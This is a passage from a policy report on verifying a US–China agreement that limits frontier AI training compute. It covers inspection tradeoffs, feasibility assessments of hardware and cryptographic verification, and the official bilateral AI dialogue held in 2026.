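Better analysis could make agreement more or less likely. It lowers $a_{\max}$, because the same data reveal more, but it also lowers $a_{\min}$, because the verifier needs less data. If better seismology had reduced Washington's demand from seven inspections to two, a deal would have been possible had Moscow kept its offer at three, but not if the same advance had led Moscow to cut its offer to one. Daley doesn't measure which effect is larger, and nobody else seems to have measured it for AI.

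Which check reveals less to the rival probably depends on who keeps the raw data. Meters on 12,500 servers that take a reading every second would produce about 97 billion readings in 90 days. A sealed cluster that repeats a piece of work and reports only "pass" or "fail" releases at most one bit per check. So a detailed check can reveal less than an aggregate one if the seal holds. If the seal fails, the rival may get the model itself. A state might prefer the sealed cluster if it fears losing secrets slowly, but would probably prefer the meters if it fears a single disastrous theft.

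Daley proposes designing the system so that evidence of compliance is kept separate from everything else and the inspected party can check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. Amodo recommends a similar approach called structured transparency, in which the two sides agree on a narrow set of claims to check and exclude weights, training data and customer data from the checks. Daley acknowledges that researchers have measured and reduced such leaks only in six limited verification tasks, which are much narrower than a whole agreement between hostile states. The rules also couldn't stop an intelligence agency from combining the declared figures with information from its own sources.

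He also wants researchers to test the system's weak points before governments commit to it. They would agree in advance on which kinds of cheating to test, disclose who paid for the work, and publish the uncertainty in the results while keeping the most sensitive methods secret. A Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing methods for verifying a nuclear test ban, which were later adopted in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI verification would need much shorter cycles, which could begin with separate national exercises.

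### How feasible researchers think it is

Published opinions range from cautious optimism to the view that verification is a mistake. Ansari is one of the more pessimistic of those who take it seriously, because the mechanisms he thinks a treaty would need most are also the least mature. Hardware controls depend on chip manufacturing being concentrated in a few companies, and he warns that this concentration may have ended by the time on-chip counters and similar devices are developed and widely used. However, he would accept devices that show signs of tampering rather than insist on unbreakable chips. That is closer to what nuclear inspectors rely on.

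*Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The report seems to contradict Ansari because the two answer somewhat different questions. Ansari rates each mechanism on its own, while Harack and colleagues consider whole agreements and find that some need only existing hardware. For the reference agreement, the Oxford timetable looks plausible at a threshold of $10^{27}$ FLOP, which requires few of Ansari's immature mechanisms, but optimistic at $10^{25}$ FLOP, which requires most of them.

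Baker and colleagues propose combining several weak methods that fail for different reasons, and they describe six layers of verification. If each layer had only a 50% chance of catching a violation and the six were independent, at least one would catch it 98% of the time. If they always failed together, the chance would be only 50%. The true figure for a treaty between major powers would be somewhere in between, because a state that can corrupt a chip's firmware may also be able to silence the staff. It is also harder to make the layers independent for hidden sites, where few of the methods work.

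The UN Scientific Advisory Board wants both technical and institutional mechanisms, as well as protection for whistleblowers, and warns that self-reporting doesn't remove the need for outside oversight. The Board is much more confident about verifying amounts of compute than about proving a model's properties, and the reference agreement covers only compute.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, brings together Chinese and Western researchers. It discusses how to turn general aims into claims that can be checked, and describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. It also considers how the two countries could do research on verification that both would trust. It concludes that the mechanisms differ in maturity, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both sides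 will take more research, testing, and discussion with government and industry.

Some people in China are interested in cryptographic verification. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of a Tsinghua University research centre, Dong argues that modern cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. That is true in principle, but nobody can yet produce such a proof for a frontier training run.

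NIPP, an American policy institute, rejects the analogy with arms control. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and that the real contest is over chips, factories, energy and talent, which methods for counting and limiting weapons were never suited to. This objection has some force against a cap on AI as a whole, but less against the reference agreement, which counts operations on listed chips and sets no limits. NIPP also thinks China gains when other countries slow down while it tries to speed up. No verification method can resolve that objection, because it is about who benefits.

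Better verification tools might not change the politics much. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya thinks the idea of an unavoidable arms race stems largely from the lack of reliable verification, but he reports no clear consensus on how much ready-to-use tools would change governments' decisions. Koopmanschap and Barten considered only technical feasibility. They didn't examine how Washington and Beijing would check each other's domestic enforcement, which the reference agreement relies on.

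### The official dialogue

The two governments have begun talks on AI but have not announced any talks on verifying training runs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held the first round in September 2026, during trade talks in New York. China's commerce ministry described it as part of the existing trade consultations, according to the Chinese financial news report *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (华尔街见闻). After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House later that month, the American side announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

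The US–China agenda on AI is modest. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) covers a speech in which Bessent said the two countries would share methods for testing models and set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious AI incidents. Sharing testing methods could help with verification later, but it doesn't let either side check what the other has trained.

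Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent AI security risks together and keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement after the talks included the understanding on military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

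Conditions aren't promising for a joint secretariat with access to American data centres. The US and China are still competing during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

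The incident channel may still help prepare for the reference agreement. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need technical staff. The reference agreement needs much the same rules, threshold and staff, but for training runs instead of incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, however, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that the present relationship allows.

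The governments scheduled the next round for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. There seems to be no public account of that round. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that one to two years of work will lead to a flexible set of technical and political channels rather than a single arms control treaty. It also notes that many Chinese ministries and agencies have a stake in AI, but none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. Washington would need to know which of them could speak for China before the two sides could agree on a threshold.
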